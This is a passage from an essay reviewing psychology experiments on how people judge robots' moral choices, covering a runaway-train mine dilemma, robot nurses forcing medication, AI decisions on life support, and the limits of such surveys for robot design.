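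Sharkey's case also relied on the limits of the systems working when she wrote, each of which could handle only one narrow kind of situation, such as a robot heading for a hole. Language models now respond to almost any situation that someone can describe or photograph, so this part of her case is out of date. Her caution is still justified, because even the best model in Cui and colleagues' test of robot safety failed many of the tasks.

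### What people expect of a robot

Philosophers who disagree about robots often appeal to what seems acceptable, and psychologists have measured what people find acceptable. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants read about a runaway train carrying four miners in a coal mine. A repairman, or in other versions an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", could switch the train to a side rail, where it would kill one miner. Participants then judged what the repairman or robot did.

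Participants expected the robot to sacrifice the one miner more strongly than they expected the man to, and they blamed the robot more for not doing so. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for the man too, but still blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing. About 30% of participants in these early studies dismissed the idea that a machine could be a moral agent. As Scheutz and Malle note, the single miner's death in this story is a side effect of saving the others, so the result doesn't show that people want robots to use someone as a means.

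In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, Malle and Scheutz describe three further studies that added drawings to the story. The first had 633 participants and four agents: a man, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot and a stationary AI system. The difference between robots and humans appeared again, but only for the mechanical-looking robot. In the group's other studies, the difference could disappear when the story's wording drew attention to the victims, for example by describing the choice as directing the train "toward the single miner".

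These studies have limits. The 633 people were divided among four agents, two decisions and two wordings, leaving about 40 for each combination. Of the 633, 28% got at least one of two simple questions about the story wrong. People may also respond differently to a robot they meet than to one they read about. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions*, in which participants talked with a real robotic head about everyday dilemmas, warns that its results may not be directly comparable with those of online studies.

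Studies using medical stories have found different results. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and Kunnari (2023) ran four experiments with 2,150 people, using stories in which a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to medicate a patient by force. Participants preferred nurses of either kind who respected the patient's wishes. They accepted forced medication less from the robot than from the human, however competent the robot seemed and whether or not the patient died afterwards. The University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals* reports that people accepted a robot's decision to disobey the chief physician.

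People don't simply want robots to produce the best outcome. They wanted the mine robot to sacrifice a man for the greater good, but they didn't want the nursing robot to force medicine on a patient for his own good. Perhaps people see switching a train as a technical job, and holding down a patient as something only a person could be entitled to do.

Decisions about ending life support fit this pattern. AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* describes eight experiments with 5,837 people. Participants generally preferred switching life support off to keeping it on, but they were less willing to accept the decision to switch it off from an AI system or robot than from a human doctor, even if the machine only gave advice. They accepted the decision to keep it on equally, whether a machine or a doctor made it.

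People's answers also depend on what they are asked. In *Ethics 4.0* (2023), people saw a carer who respected a patient's autonomy as warmer than one who put the patient's health first, but as less competent and less trustworthy. A care home that surveyed its residents about trust might therefore build a robot more willing to override their wishes than if it had asked them what was acceptable.

None of these results can establish what a robot ought to do. People's judgements changed when the robot looked more human, although the miners' situation was the same. If four lives matter more than one, they matter more whatever the robot looks like. Majorities can also be wrong, as they have been about how to treat human patients.

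A design team still has good reasons to study them. If a resident expects the robot to respect his refusal, he may tell it things he would hide from a nurse, so the home has to meet that expectation or correct it before he speaks. The findings about appearance are also a reason for caution. A manufacturer might be blamed less for a robot that stood by while someone was hurt if the robot had a human-looking face, but that would be a bad reason to give it one.
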